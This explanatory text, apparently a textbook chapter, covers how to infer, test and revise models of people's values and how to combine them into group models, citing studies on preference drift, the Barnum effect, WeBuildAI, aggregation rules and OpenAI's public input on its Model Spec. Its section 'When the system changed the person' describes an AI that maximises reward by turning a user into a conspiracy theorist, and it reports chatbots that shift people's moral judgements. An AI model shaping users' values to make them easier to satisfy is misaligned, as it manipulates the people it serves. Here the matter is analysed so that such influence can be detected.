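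AI models are poor at inferring when a user's preferences have changed. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on six months of simulated conversations in which a life event changed a user's preference. When the models were wrong, they all chose the outdated preference more often than chance would predict. In a further test of two newer models, adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Asking the user one direct question could therefore be more useful than having a long record of past conversations.

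### When the system changed the person

A model can also begin to fit better because the person's values have changed to match it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. If each exposure is scored by what Bob wants at the time, the first scores −100 and each later one +100. A system that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore convert him. Retraining it on his new answers may not help, because he now sincerely wants what it shows him.

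Experiments suggest that AI systems can shift people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for stricter standards, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings didn't change for acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot, though they found both chatbots equally convincing.

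The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift even without persuasion. Ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Drift could therefore be mistaken for persuasion, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out.

An AI system can change people's preferences without trying to persuade them. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI later, even if they had first wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences towards AI only when the conversations turned personal.

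Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. An analyst can estimate this difference by randomly choosing some people to get access later than others. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a simpler design, in which participants answered moral dilemmas before using a language model and again two weeks later without it. This helps separate lasting change from brief compliance.

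It also helps to keep an unrevised copy of the old model. If that copy predicts Amber's choices better now than it did when it was new, the cause can't be a change in the model. Either Amber has become more like the model's description of her, or she now faces choices that are easier to predict.

### Which version of a person to follow

Even a perfect record of someone's changing values doesn't settle which version should guide a decision. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. They compare eight possible rules for such cases, including these six:

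| Version to follow | Argument for it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever she is at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Her latest self | People often refine their views over time | Ignores how she came to hold the new view |
| Her original self | Later influence can't change the standard | Prevents her from legitimately changing her mind |
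| Who she would have become without the system | Allows natural change | Rules out help that improves on natural change |
| An ideal self, such as one free of bias | Avoids known mistakes | Someone has to decide what is ideal |
| Every self she could become | Harms none of them | May allow the system to do nothing at all |

The other two rules limit the system: one forbids any influence, and the other makes it plan only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Following the original self's preferences can even produce a later self who rejects them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he will hate the life.

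Kanwal and Tran argue that we should govern how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. That is a sensible standard for designing a system, but it leaves open what to do for someone who has already changed and now endorses the result.

An inferred value model describes a person's values, so it can avoid part of the problem by keeping several dated versions. When a decision has to be made, the person's current self has the strongest claim if the person confirms the change and the system didn't cause it. An earlier instruction deserves more weight if, like Alice's, it was meant to cover exactly this situation. The analyst can ask in advance, "If you later ask for the opposite, what should we do?"

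### When to re-estimate

One surprising choice is not a reason to revise a model. If a model predicts each of 20 choices with 90% confidence, it should get about two wrong, and it will get five or more wrong by chance about 4% of the time, so it is reasonable to investigate after five errors. A major life event, or a person's report that her views have changed, is also a good reason to investigate.

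The analyst then repeats about ten old questions with the original wording, including some difficult ones. Asking each question twice within a session, with others in between, gives a measure of the person's own consistency. The first survey should already have done the same, so that the two sessions can be compared:

disagreement between sessions − average disagreement within sessions = (p₁ − p₂)²

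Here p₁ and p₂ are her probabilities of choosing a particular option in the two sessions. If she chose it 90% of the time in March and 30% in June, pairs of answers from the same session would disagree 30% of the time on average, and pairs from different sessions would disagree 66% of the time. The difference is 0.36, or 0.6². If she hasn't changed, the expected difference is zero however careless she is. Small changes are hard to detect, since a drop from 60% to 50% produces a difference of only 0.01.

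The formula assumes she answers each question afresh every time. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will look too consistent within the session, and ordinary noise between sessions will look like a change of mind. The analyst can estimate how large a difference chance could produce by randomly reassigning each question's four answers to the two sessions many times and recalculating the difference each time.

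Before showing Amber her old answers, the analyst should ask whether anything has changed and why. The results then point to a response:

| Pattern | Probable reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| She gives her old answers, but the model fails on new questions | The model was wrong from the start | Check the value list, then the labels, then the priorities |
| She contradicts herself as much within a session as between sessions | Carelessness or close calls | Average her answers and report more uncertainty |
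| Her answers differ between contexts but are consistent within each | Context | Keep both versions |
| Her answers differ between sessions, and the new ones last | A change of mind | Confirm it with her, then update |
| Her answers move towards what the system recommended | Possible influence | Keep the old version, compare her with non-users, and ask her before updating |

The analyst should re-estimate the person's priorities if the difference is larger than chance would explain and the new answers hold up in a later session. The person's confirmation can replace the later session if she can say what changed and the system is unlikely to have caused the change.

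The analyst should use only her newer choices to estimate the values that changed, but can keep the older ones as evidence about the rest. If landscape mattered three times as much to her as cost in March, and the reverse was true in June, pooling all her choices would make the two look about equally important, which was never true of her.

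## Testing the revised model

Suppose an analyst has added care to Amber's value list, corrected the labels on her comments and asked her new questions. The analyst can then test the revised model in two ways, though a wrong model can pass either test. The first is to check whether the revised model predicts held-out choices, meaning choices that weren't used to fit it. The second is to show Amber the model and ask whether she recognises herself in it.

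### What each test misses

Testing Amber's new model against her old one requires choices for which the two models make different predictions. Held-out choices from her original set of proposals can't distinguish them, because care and mental health rise and fall together in all of those proposals.

Suppose the old and revised models make the same prediction for 45 of 50 choices. Only the other five can show which model is better. If the revision made no real difference, the revised model would still do better on at least three of those five half the time. With ten disagreements, it would do better on eight or more by luck only about 5% of the time.

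An accuracy figure also needs an upper limit and a baseline to compare it with. Amber's own inconsistency limits how accurate any model of her can be. The baseline can be high. If 80% of residents would allow visits to nursing homes, a model with no information about Amber has an 80% chance of predicting her answer by choosing the majority's. A team testing the Súdwest-Fryslân models would have to ask new questions, because a single allocation of points leaves no answers to hold out for testing.

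Only Amber can confirm that a reason is hers, so the analyst also has to ask her. But the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely defend choices they never made, and they may accept a wrong model just as readily.

### A month of conversations with a chatbot

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how 20 people in their twenties reacted to values an AI had inferred about them. The participants first chatted with a bot called Day for about a month, sending 159 messages each on average. The researchers had instructed the bot to act like a curious friend, with no mention of values. Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which divides his ten values more finely into 19. In a long interview, they then judged the AI's inferences in three stages:

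1. **Topics.** Participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed, arranged by areas of life such as work and culture. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that it was accurate.
2. **Answers.** Participants rated four unlabelled AI-written answers to each of five questions, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The AI based one answer on their chats, one on their questionnaire scores, one on random values and one on the opposite of their views. Three of the questions were ones the participant would ask a potential friend.
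3. **Charts.** The AI completed the questionnaire as it thought the participant would. Participants then chose between unlabelled charts of values in three pairs: their own questionnaire chart or its opposite, the AI's chart or its opposite, and their own chart or the AI's. Afterwards they could read the AI's reasons for all 57 answers.

The table shows the ratings from the second stage, converted so that 1 is 0% and 6 is 100%.

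| Basis of the answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Questionnaire | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite views | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

The 77% for chat-based answers looks less impressive beside the 51% for random values. Some participants gave the random answers middling scores because those answers were pleasant, or general enough to suit anyone. The small lead of chats over the questionnaire may also have little to do with values, because the chat-based answers imitated the participant's writing style and the rating scale combined what an answer said with how it sounded.

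In the last blind comparison, 15 participants preferred their own questionnaire chart and five preferred the AI's. The questionnaire wasn't a perfect standard either. One of the five realised she had misread some of the statements, and another said she tended to pick answers in the middle of the scale.

The AI's questionnaire answers were within one point of the participant's 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time. For one value, forming your own ideas, the AI came within one point in 75% of cases, but the weighted kappa was 0.01, barely above chance. This is probably because most participants rated this value highly, so the AI could be close for nearly everyone without distinguishing between them.

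The AI consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably learned this bias from its training data. The chats may also have contributed, since only 6% of the topics concerned culture.

The AI also treated silence as indifference. One PhD student rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the AI rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. Other inferences relied on trivial evidence. Another student rated his interest in wealth 5, but the AI rated it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. The AI could also exaggerate. It gave a participant who enjoyed provoking reactions from the bot a 5 for wanting power over others, although he had given himself a 2.

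When participants explained what was missing, they often said the bot had seen only part of their lives, such as their job or whatever had occupied them that month. Some thought the bot had identified the right value but misjudged how strongly they held it. Others said it lacked cultural nuance, or the understanding a friend gains by seeing how someone reacts in many situations. The study used AI models from 2025. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have little evidence about parts of a person's life that the person hadn't mentioned.

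### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, which is an opinion about AI in general. Most participants still preferred their own chart to the AI's. Yun and colleagues present their findings as evidence of how people perceive the AI, not of whether its inferences were right.

They also found that the explanations changed people's minds. When the student who had given national security a 5 read that he didn't really think about it, he agreed. His agreement doesn't show whether he learned something about himself or was persuaded by a fluent explanation to disown a value he holds.

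People also accept generic descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, handed each a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book. On average, the students rated the sketch 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their personality and marked 10.2 of the statements as true. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves.

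Forer's explanation was that such statements are true of nearly everyone. People differ in how strong each trait is and how much it matters relative to the others, and the sketch left this out. A value list has the same weakness. Almost any resident will agree that she cares about both costs and the landscape, so her agreement is weak evidence that the model describes her. The analyst learns more by asking how she ranks them.

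Forer's figures also suggest that objections are more informative than agreement. His students accepted about 78% of statements that had nothing to do with their test results. Suppose Amber would accept 95% of the statements an analyst correctly inferred from her own data. If a statement is equally likely to be one kind or the other, the probability that it came from her data changes as follows:

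- If she accepts it: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.78) = 55%
- If she rejects it: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.22) = 19%

An overall rating can hide such objections. One student accepted only five of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still gave the test behind it a 4. Forer concluded that people are more likely to be misled when they judge a whole description than when they judge each statement separately.

In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) review the research that followed and object to calling people gullible, since general statements often do fit and people can usually reject specific ones that are false. Most studies found that people rated a description as more accurate if the experimenter said it was specifically for them, or if it was flattering. Both effects are likely to raise people's ratings of an inferred model of their values, because the model is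 presented as being about them and most values are flattering to have.

### Decoy profiles and blind order

A decoy is a profile that doesn't belong to the person judging it. If Amber sees her own profile among several decoys, in random order and without labels, she can't prefer it just because someone told her it was hers.

A generic decoy profile is harder to reject than an opposite one. In a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene, which Dickson and Kelly describe, people rated a generic profile as more accurate than their real test results, but also as less individual. A generic decoy could therefore score higher than a correct model if the analyst asks only about accuracy. The analyst should also ask how well each profile distinguishes Amber from other people.

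Four decoys are particularly useful for testing a value model:

| Decoy | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The average ranking of all participants | Whether the model captures anything individual |
| Another participant's ranking | Whether she would accept any realistic profile |
| Her own model before the revision | Whether the revision was an improvement |
| Her revised model with one disputed pair swapped | Whether that part of the order is right |

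All the profiles should have the same format and similar wording, or the person may recognise hers by its style. It is better for her to rank them than to rate each one separately. In the chatbot study, one participant gave 6 out of 6 to both the answer based on his chats and its opposite, because he agreed with parts of each.

A single correct pick is weak evidence, because Amber has a one in four chance of choosing her own profile from four by luck. Among 20 people, about five would pick their own profile by luck, but ten or more would do so only 1.4% of the time. Decoys are therefore more useful for testing whether a method of revision works than whether one person's model is right. If Amber's priorities are close to the average, she may also be unable to tell her profile from the average one, even though her model is correct.

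### Choosing between two models of yourself

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people compare two models of their own priorities. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. Its staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations helped design software to decide where each donation should go.

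Participants first made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty and other factors. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could then write their own rules by assigning points to the factors. Writing the rules helped some of them notice inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the researchers could retrain their fitted models.

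Fifteen participants completed all the sessions. Before the comparison, they made 50 new choices, which the researchers used to test both models. Each participant then saw the two models as graphs labelled "Model X" and "Model Y", with each model's accuracy. A researcher went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.

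Lee and colleagues report accuracy for 14 of the 15. The fitted models predicted an average of 83% of the new choices and the rules 78%. The fitted model was more accurate for ten people, the rules for three, and one person's models tied. Individual results varied widely:

| Participant | Fitted model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer | 56% | 80% |
| A food pantry worker | 94% | 92% |
| The director of a shelter and food pantry | 90% | 76% |

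The volunteer's fitted model was barely better than guessing, and the food pantry worker's two models differed by one choice out of 50. The director chose his own rules even though they were less accurate, because he didn't trust his case-by-case answers and thought a policy should follow from principles. Testing on held-out choices uses such answers as the standard, which he rejected. His fitted model would better predict his choices, but there is a stronger case for using his rules to make decisions on his behalf.

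A staff member at the nonprofit had the opposite reaction. Her rules prioritized poverty and income, while her choices gave more weight to practical matters such as travel time. She chose the fitted model because she thought it reflected what mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out people's ideals, while individual cases make them think about emotions and practical limits. An analyst who revises a model by asking a different kind of question may therefore get a different answer without correcting an error.

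The comparison was blind, but participants saw the accuracy figures before they chose, so it didn't separate recognition from prediction. Many had also built the fitted model last, so it reflected their most recent thinking. Because both models were the participant's own, the study can't show whether anyone would have accepted a stranger's model.

### A test protocol

An analyst can combine these methods in one procedure. The order of the steps matters, because seeing a model may influence Amber's choices, and reading an explanation may influence what she thinks of the model.

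1. **Prepare the choices.** Set some choices aside before revising the model. Then add new ones on which the old and revised models disagree, and write down both models' predictions.
2. **Ask for her choices.** Amber makes these choices before she sees any profile. A few repeated questions measure her consistency.
3. **Show the profiles blind.** She ranks her revised profile and several decoys by accuracy, then by how well each sets her apart from others. Software presents them in random order, without explanations.
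4. **Let her object to each part.** The analyst reveals which profile is hers. She marks each value and its definition, each label on her justifications, each link between a value and an option, and each step in the ranking as right, wrong or unclear.
5. **Explain the inferences.** She now sees the evidence for each part and the best evidence against it. The analyst records any change of mind separately from her first answer.
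6. **Repeat after a delay.** A few weeks later, she repeats the second, third and fourth steps with new choices and a new order.

In the fourth step, the analyst can tell Amber that a few details are deliberately wrong, without saying which. If she accepts most of these errors, her approval of the other details is weak evidence that they are right. The analyst should point out the errors to her before moving on to the explanations, so that she doesn't leave with a false idea of her own model.

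In the repeat, the analyst should compare her new answers with the written record, not with what she remembers. Forer asked 32 of his students what rating they had given the sketch three weeks earlier. Sixteen had given it a 5, but only eight remembered doing so. By then they knew about the trick, and Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem.

A delay can show whether her approval was a passing reaction, but it won't necessarily undo persuasion. In the chatbot experiment on moral judgements, the effect of persuasion lasted at least two weeks. The blind ranking and the objections therefore come before the explanations.

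The two tests can give different results:

| Predicts her new choices | She recognises herself | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The revision probably worked | Confirm it in the repeat |
| Yes | No | The explanation is wrong, or she rejects the way she chose | Ask which part is wrong, and offer options that separate the values involved |
| No | Yes | The profile is generic or flattering, it describes her ideals, or the model misjudges how she turns values into choices | Check her ranking of the decoys, and ask what she expects each option to do |
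| No | No | The revision failed | Start again with the value list |

### When to stop revising

There is no agreed point at which an inferred value model is good enough. Liscio and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that the process works as intended, from validation, which checks that it satisfies the people who use it. They call deciding when the results are ready to use an open research problem, and compare it to judging saturation in qualitative research, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. Their criteria include whether the people concerned approve of each step, how much time and effort it takes them, and whether the results are levelling off.

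The comparison works best for the value list. An analyst can read randomly chosen justifications until no more missing values turn up, but a short run without any is weak evidence that the list is complete. If 10% of all justifications expressed a missing value, a sample of 30 would contain none of them about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Finding none in 30 therefore makes a rate of 10% or more unlikely, but a rate of 5% is still quite possible. Ruling out 5% with similar confidence takes a sample of about 60.

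Levelling off is a less reliable sign that a model has someone's priorities right. Weights tend to settle as choices accumulate, whether or not the model is right, because each new choice is a smaller share of the total. Amber's old model would have settled on its inflated weight for mental health. Stability is evidence for a model only if the new choices could have changed the result.

If the analyst keeps revising the model after seeing how it did on the held-out choices, those choices begin to shape the model and no longer provide an independent test. Even with new choices each time, one of many revisions may succeed by luck. If an analyst tries ten revisions that are no better than the old model, testing each on ten new choices where it disagrees with the old model, there is a 43% chance that at least one revision predicts eight or more correctly. The analyst should therefore keep one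 set of choices unused until the model seems finished.

The effort required also affects whose models get tested. Lee and colleagues began with 23 participants and held four or five sessions with those who stayed for the whole year, but eight dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed. A very thorough procedure may produce well-tested models only of people with time to spare. A team with hundreds of participants could run the full protocol on a random sample and give everyone else the chance to object to each part.

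A reasonable rule is to stop when the revised model predicts the unused choices at least as well as the old one, Amber has no remaining objection that could affect the decision, and both results hold in the repeat. If the latest revision doesn't predict her choices any better and she doesn't prefer it in the blind ranking, the analyst should go back to the previous version.

Sometimes it makes sense to stop sooner. If Amber keeps reversing her ranking of cost and landscape, another round is unlikely to settle it, and the analyst should record the ranking as undecided. If the same policy would be best for her under either ranking, the analyst can leave the question open. Liscio and colleagues also say that people need explicit channels for questioning the results, so a new objection from Amber should be enough to reopen a model that has already passed testing.

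## Correcting a model of a group's values

A municipality has to set one energy policy for everyone, so it combines its models of individual residents into a model of the group. A resident can accept the model of her own values and still object to the group model. The three errors that Amber might find all concern her own model. Such errors can carry over into the group model, which can also have errors that none of the individual models has.

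### Four explanations for one objection

Suppose residents complain that the group model gives the landscape too little weight. There are four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The individual models contain errors | Have a random sample of participants test their own models, then recompute the group result | Correct the individual models |
| Some people never took part | Compare participants with the whole population, and interview people who stayed away | Recruit them, or give similar participants more weight |
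| Members reject the rule that combines the models | Compute the result under several rules and ask which rule members would accept | Change the rule |
| Members really disagree | See whether the split remains after the other checks | Report the disagreement and leave it in the model |

The individual models are worth checking first, because their errors can look like any of the other problems. For example, a classifier that misses mentions of the landscape mostly in farmers' justifications creates a false disagreement between farmers and townspeople. Random errors partly cancel out in a large group, but errors in the same direction don't. If every resident's weight for cost is 0.1 too high, the group's weight will be 0.1 too high under all the rules discussed below.

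Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend public money, often leaves out many residents. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) reports that 137,622 people voted in the 2023 round in Paris, one of the most successful programmes of this kind. That was about 6.5% of residents. The paper also cites research showing that low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens.

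Weighting can correct for uneven participation if at least some people from each group take part. Suppose two neighbourhoods are equally large, but 80 participants come from the first and only 20 from the second. Everyone in the first gives privacy a weight of 0.2, and everyone in the second gives it 0.6. The simple average is 0.28. Giving the neighbourhoods equal influence raises it to 0.4. Each participant from the second neighbourhood then counts four times as much as one from the first, so misreading their justification also shifts the average four times as much. If nobody from the second neighbourhood takes part, no weighting can recover its priorities.

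### Choosing how to combine priorities

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the group result that is closest to the individual ones. For a single value, they minimise

distance = [Σ w_i × |x_i − g|^p]^(1/p)

Here x_i is person i's priority for the value, g is the group's priority, and w_i is person i's influence. If there are several values, the sum covers all of them. The exponent p sets how much large distances count. Someone twice as far from the group result counts twice as much at p = 1 and 1,024 times as much (2^10) at p = 10, so a higher p moves the result towards the people furthest away.

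Suppose three people with equal influence weight privacy at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| How it is calculated | Median | Mean | Midpoint of the lowest and highest |
| Average distance from the three people | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Largest distance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Error if the 0.8 was a misreading of 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
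| Error if one 0.2 was a misreading of 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first rule utilitarian, because it favours the majority, and the last egalitarian, because it minimises the worst-placed person's distance.

If the 0.8 was a misreading of 0.2, the correct group weight is 0.2 under every rule. The last rule is then furthest off, and the median is right despite the mistake. But the median isn't always the safest choice. If one of the 0.2s should have been 0.8, the correct median is 0.8 and the computed one is off by 0.6, while the midpoint is 0.5 with or without that mistake.

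In larger groups, a few errors have little effect on the median when most people agree. If 999 people are at 0.2 and a misreading puts one more at 0.8, the median stays at 0.2 and the mean rises to 0.2006, but the midpoint still jumps to 0.5. When a group is almost evenly split, a few errors can change the median a lot. With 51 people at 0.2 and 49 at 0.8, correcting two labels can move it from 0.2 to 0.8, while the mean moves only from 0.494 to 0.506. An analyst can therefore work out how many individual models would have to be wrong to change the group's ranking, and compare that number with the error rate found in the sample.

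### What happened with real data

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on rankings estimated for 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân survey, giving each participant equal influence. The table shows each value's position in the group ranking, from 1 (highest) to 5 (lowest).

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
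| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Moving from the first row to the last reduced the largest gap between a participant's position for a value and the group's from 3.0 places to 2.0, while the average gap grew by at most 8%. However, all five values tie in the last row, because the group contains people with opposite priorities and the midpoint between opposites is the middle of the scale. The last row makes the largest gap as small as possible, but it gives the municipality no priorities.

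The same thing happened when the researchers combined the value-option matrices. At p = 1, every entry was 0, because no link between a value and an option had majority support. Without a limit on p, every entry was 0.5. The mean was more informative, showing, for example, that 45.2% of participants linked leadership to the option in which the municipality takes the lead.

A zero in these matrices may also mean that a person didn't mention a link, rather than that they rejected it. The mean entries add up to fewer than three ones per person, compared with about 16 after the combined method in the earlier study by Liscio and colleagues, so the matrices seem to record only the links that people wrote about. If so, the zeros at p = 1 show only that most participants didn't mention a given link.

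The second test covered 34 European countries and two values, religiosity and permissiveness. Each country's priority for religiosity was the share of its citizens who consider religion important. A group result above 0.5 ranks religiosity above permissiveness.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence for each country | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Influence proportional to population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

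When countries are weighted by population, the order of the two values reverses between p = 2 and p = 3, even though no country's answers change. In the last column, population no longer matters. The result of 0.580 is the midpoint between Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), so the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

### Protecting minorities and resisting false reports

Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 when people's values are similar and a high p when they are far apart. They suggest an intermediate p to compensate for the low turnout of poorer residents, but concede that the right p is hard to find. Giving poorer residents' responses more weight is a more direct remedy, because raising p gives more influence to anyone with unusual priorities. The person furthest from the group result could be a wealthy landowner, while poorer residents may have ordinary priorities and still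 be underrepresented.

A very high p also protects the most extreme individual rather than the minority as a group. Suppose 60 people weight privacy at 0.2, 39 at 0.8 and one at 1.0. The midpoint is 0.6 and the median is 0.2, and both would be the same if the 39 had never taken part. Only the mean, 0.44, reflects how many of them there are, but Baharav and colleagues proved that even the mean can produce a ranking that ignores a minority.

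The rules for combining people's values that respond most to unusual priorities also give people the most reason to exaggerate. Suppose two residents each give privacy a weight of 0.2, and a third, whose true weight is 0.6, wants the group's weight to match hers.

| Rule | She reports 0.6 | She reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Midpoint | 0.40 | 0.60 |

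Under the midpoint rule, she gets exactly what she wants by exaggerating. The other two can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the group weight to 0.5, but the model then reflects tactics instead of values. Exaggerating doesn't help her under the median rule. She is already above the median, so a higher report doesn't move it, and a report below the median can only pull it further from her true weight. This protection applies to one value at a time, and it fails if someone can invent extra participants.

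Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian result, especially in small or like-minded groups. In Súdwest-Fryslân, the genuine rankings were probably so far apart that one more extreme ranking would have changed little. Liscio and colleagues say that how to design procedures that encourage honest answers is an open problem, and they want researchers to measure how well both the individual steps and the whole process withstand dishonest participants.

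A genuine minority, a misreading and a deliberate exaggeration can all produce the same 0.8, and the analyst can't tell them apart by changing p. But a high p makes the result depend on only a few people, so the analyst can feasibly check those people's models with them before combining anything. The analyst can also leave out each of them in turn and see whether the group's ranking changes. The published result should mention any change, but a change isn't a reason to exclude someone.

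Members may object to the rule for combining individual models, even if every model is right. It is best to agree on a rule before anyone knows which values it will favour. If people can't agree, Liscio and colleagues suggest computing the group's values under more than one principle. A municipality could then publish the results side by side and note which priorities are the same in all of them.

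### When one consensus represents nobody

Suppose 50 people weight privacy at 0.1 and another 50 at 0.9. The mean and the midpoint are both 0.5, which is 0.4 away from every person's weight. Any number from 0.1 to 0.9 is a median. Liscio and colleagues recommend computing several consensuses in such cases, one for each cluster of people with similar priorities. Here the model would describe two groups of 50, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

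People can also agree on a value's importance but disagree about its meaning. In an example from Abia Alonso and colleagues, some people associate security with gun control and others with being able to defend themselves with a gun. If half the group thinks gun control promotes security (+1) and the other half thinks it harms security (−1), the average is 0, and the group model would treat gun control as irrelevant to security, which nobody in the group believes.

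They propose either clustering people by what they mean by "security" or splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security". Splitting, a form of re-identification, works better if people recognise both new values but rank them differently. Clustering works better if each side thinks the other has misunderstood what security is.

More clusters always fit the data at least as well, and with one cluster per person the fit is perfect. An analyst therefore needs some evidence that the clusters are real:

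- Clusters found in one random half of the participants should reappear in the other half.
- They should remain after people have corrected the labels on their justifications.
- Members should prefer their own cluster's profile to another cluster's when they see both without names.

Clusters that follow the boundary between two annotation teams or two languages deserve particular suspicion, because the labelling may have created them.

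People with different values may still agree on what to do. If both clusters would choose the same energy policy, the municipality can go ahead without deciding whose priorities are right. Abia Alonso and colleagues propose taking decisions into account from the start, by choosing the model of the group that leads to decisions most similar to those the group's members would make. They call this minimal decision divergence and plan to develop a method for it.

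The result of such a method depends on how it measures similarity. Suppose one resident weights cost at 0.9 and landscape at 0.1, and another does the reverse. Option A scores 10 for cost and 0 for landscape, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 5.5 on both. C scores highest under the average weights, but neither resident would choose it, so a method that counts only matching choices would reject it. A good measure should count C as a compromise, because it is worth 5.5 to each resident, while A and B are each worth 9 to one and only 1 to the other.

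Discussion is another way to deal with a split. According to Abia Alonso and colleagues, it can help people agree on what a value means even if they still rank it differently, but it can also produce groupthink or push people further apart. Because discussion can change people's values, the analyst should keep the models made before the discussion.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's AI models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise it using the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant considered 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each one, and explained their rankings.

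The researchers then had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures support for the Model Spec only indirectly, because participants never judged its text. The figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from what the model had already learned about people's tastes.

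OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals and an AI model checked whether participants' justifications supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher-led method is harder to scale up.

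The proposals then went through internal review, with mixed results. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the project, lists three of them:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the rule on political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The rule now applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
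| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

OpenAI (2025) included the clarification in the Model Spec of 27 October, which still prohibited tailored political persuasion and, in most contexts, erotica. The company had planned to offer erotica to verified adults but dropped the plans in March 2026 after investors and its own staff raised safety concerns, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

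OpenAI turned down the two proposals knowing that many participants wanted them, so the rejections don't show that it misunderstood the participants. There was a case for rejecting them, since participants had judged individual answers without weighing wider effects such as mass political manipulation. But a document revised in this way describes a company's policy after consultation, not the public's values. An organisation that consults people should publish what they wanted separately from what it decided, so that readers don't mistake its decisions for the participants' views.

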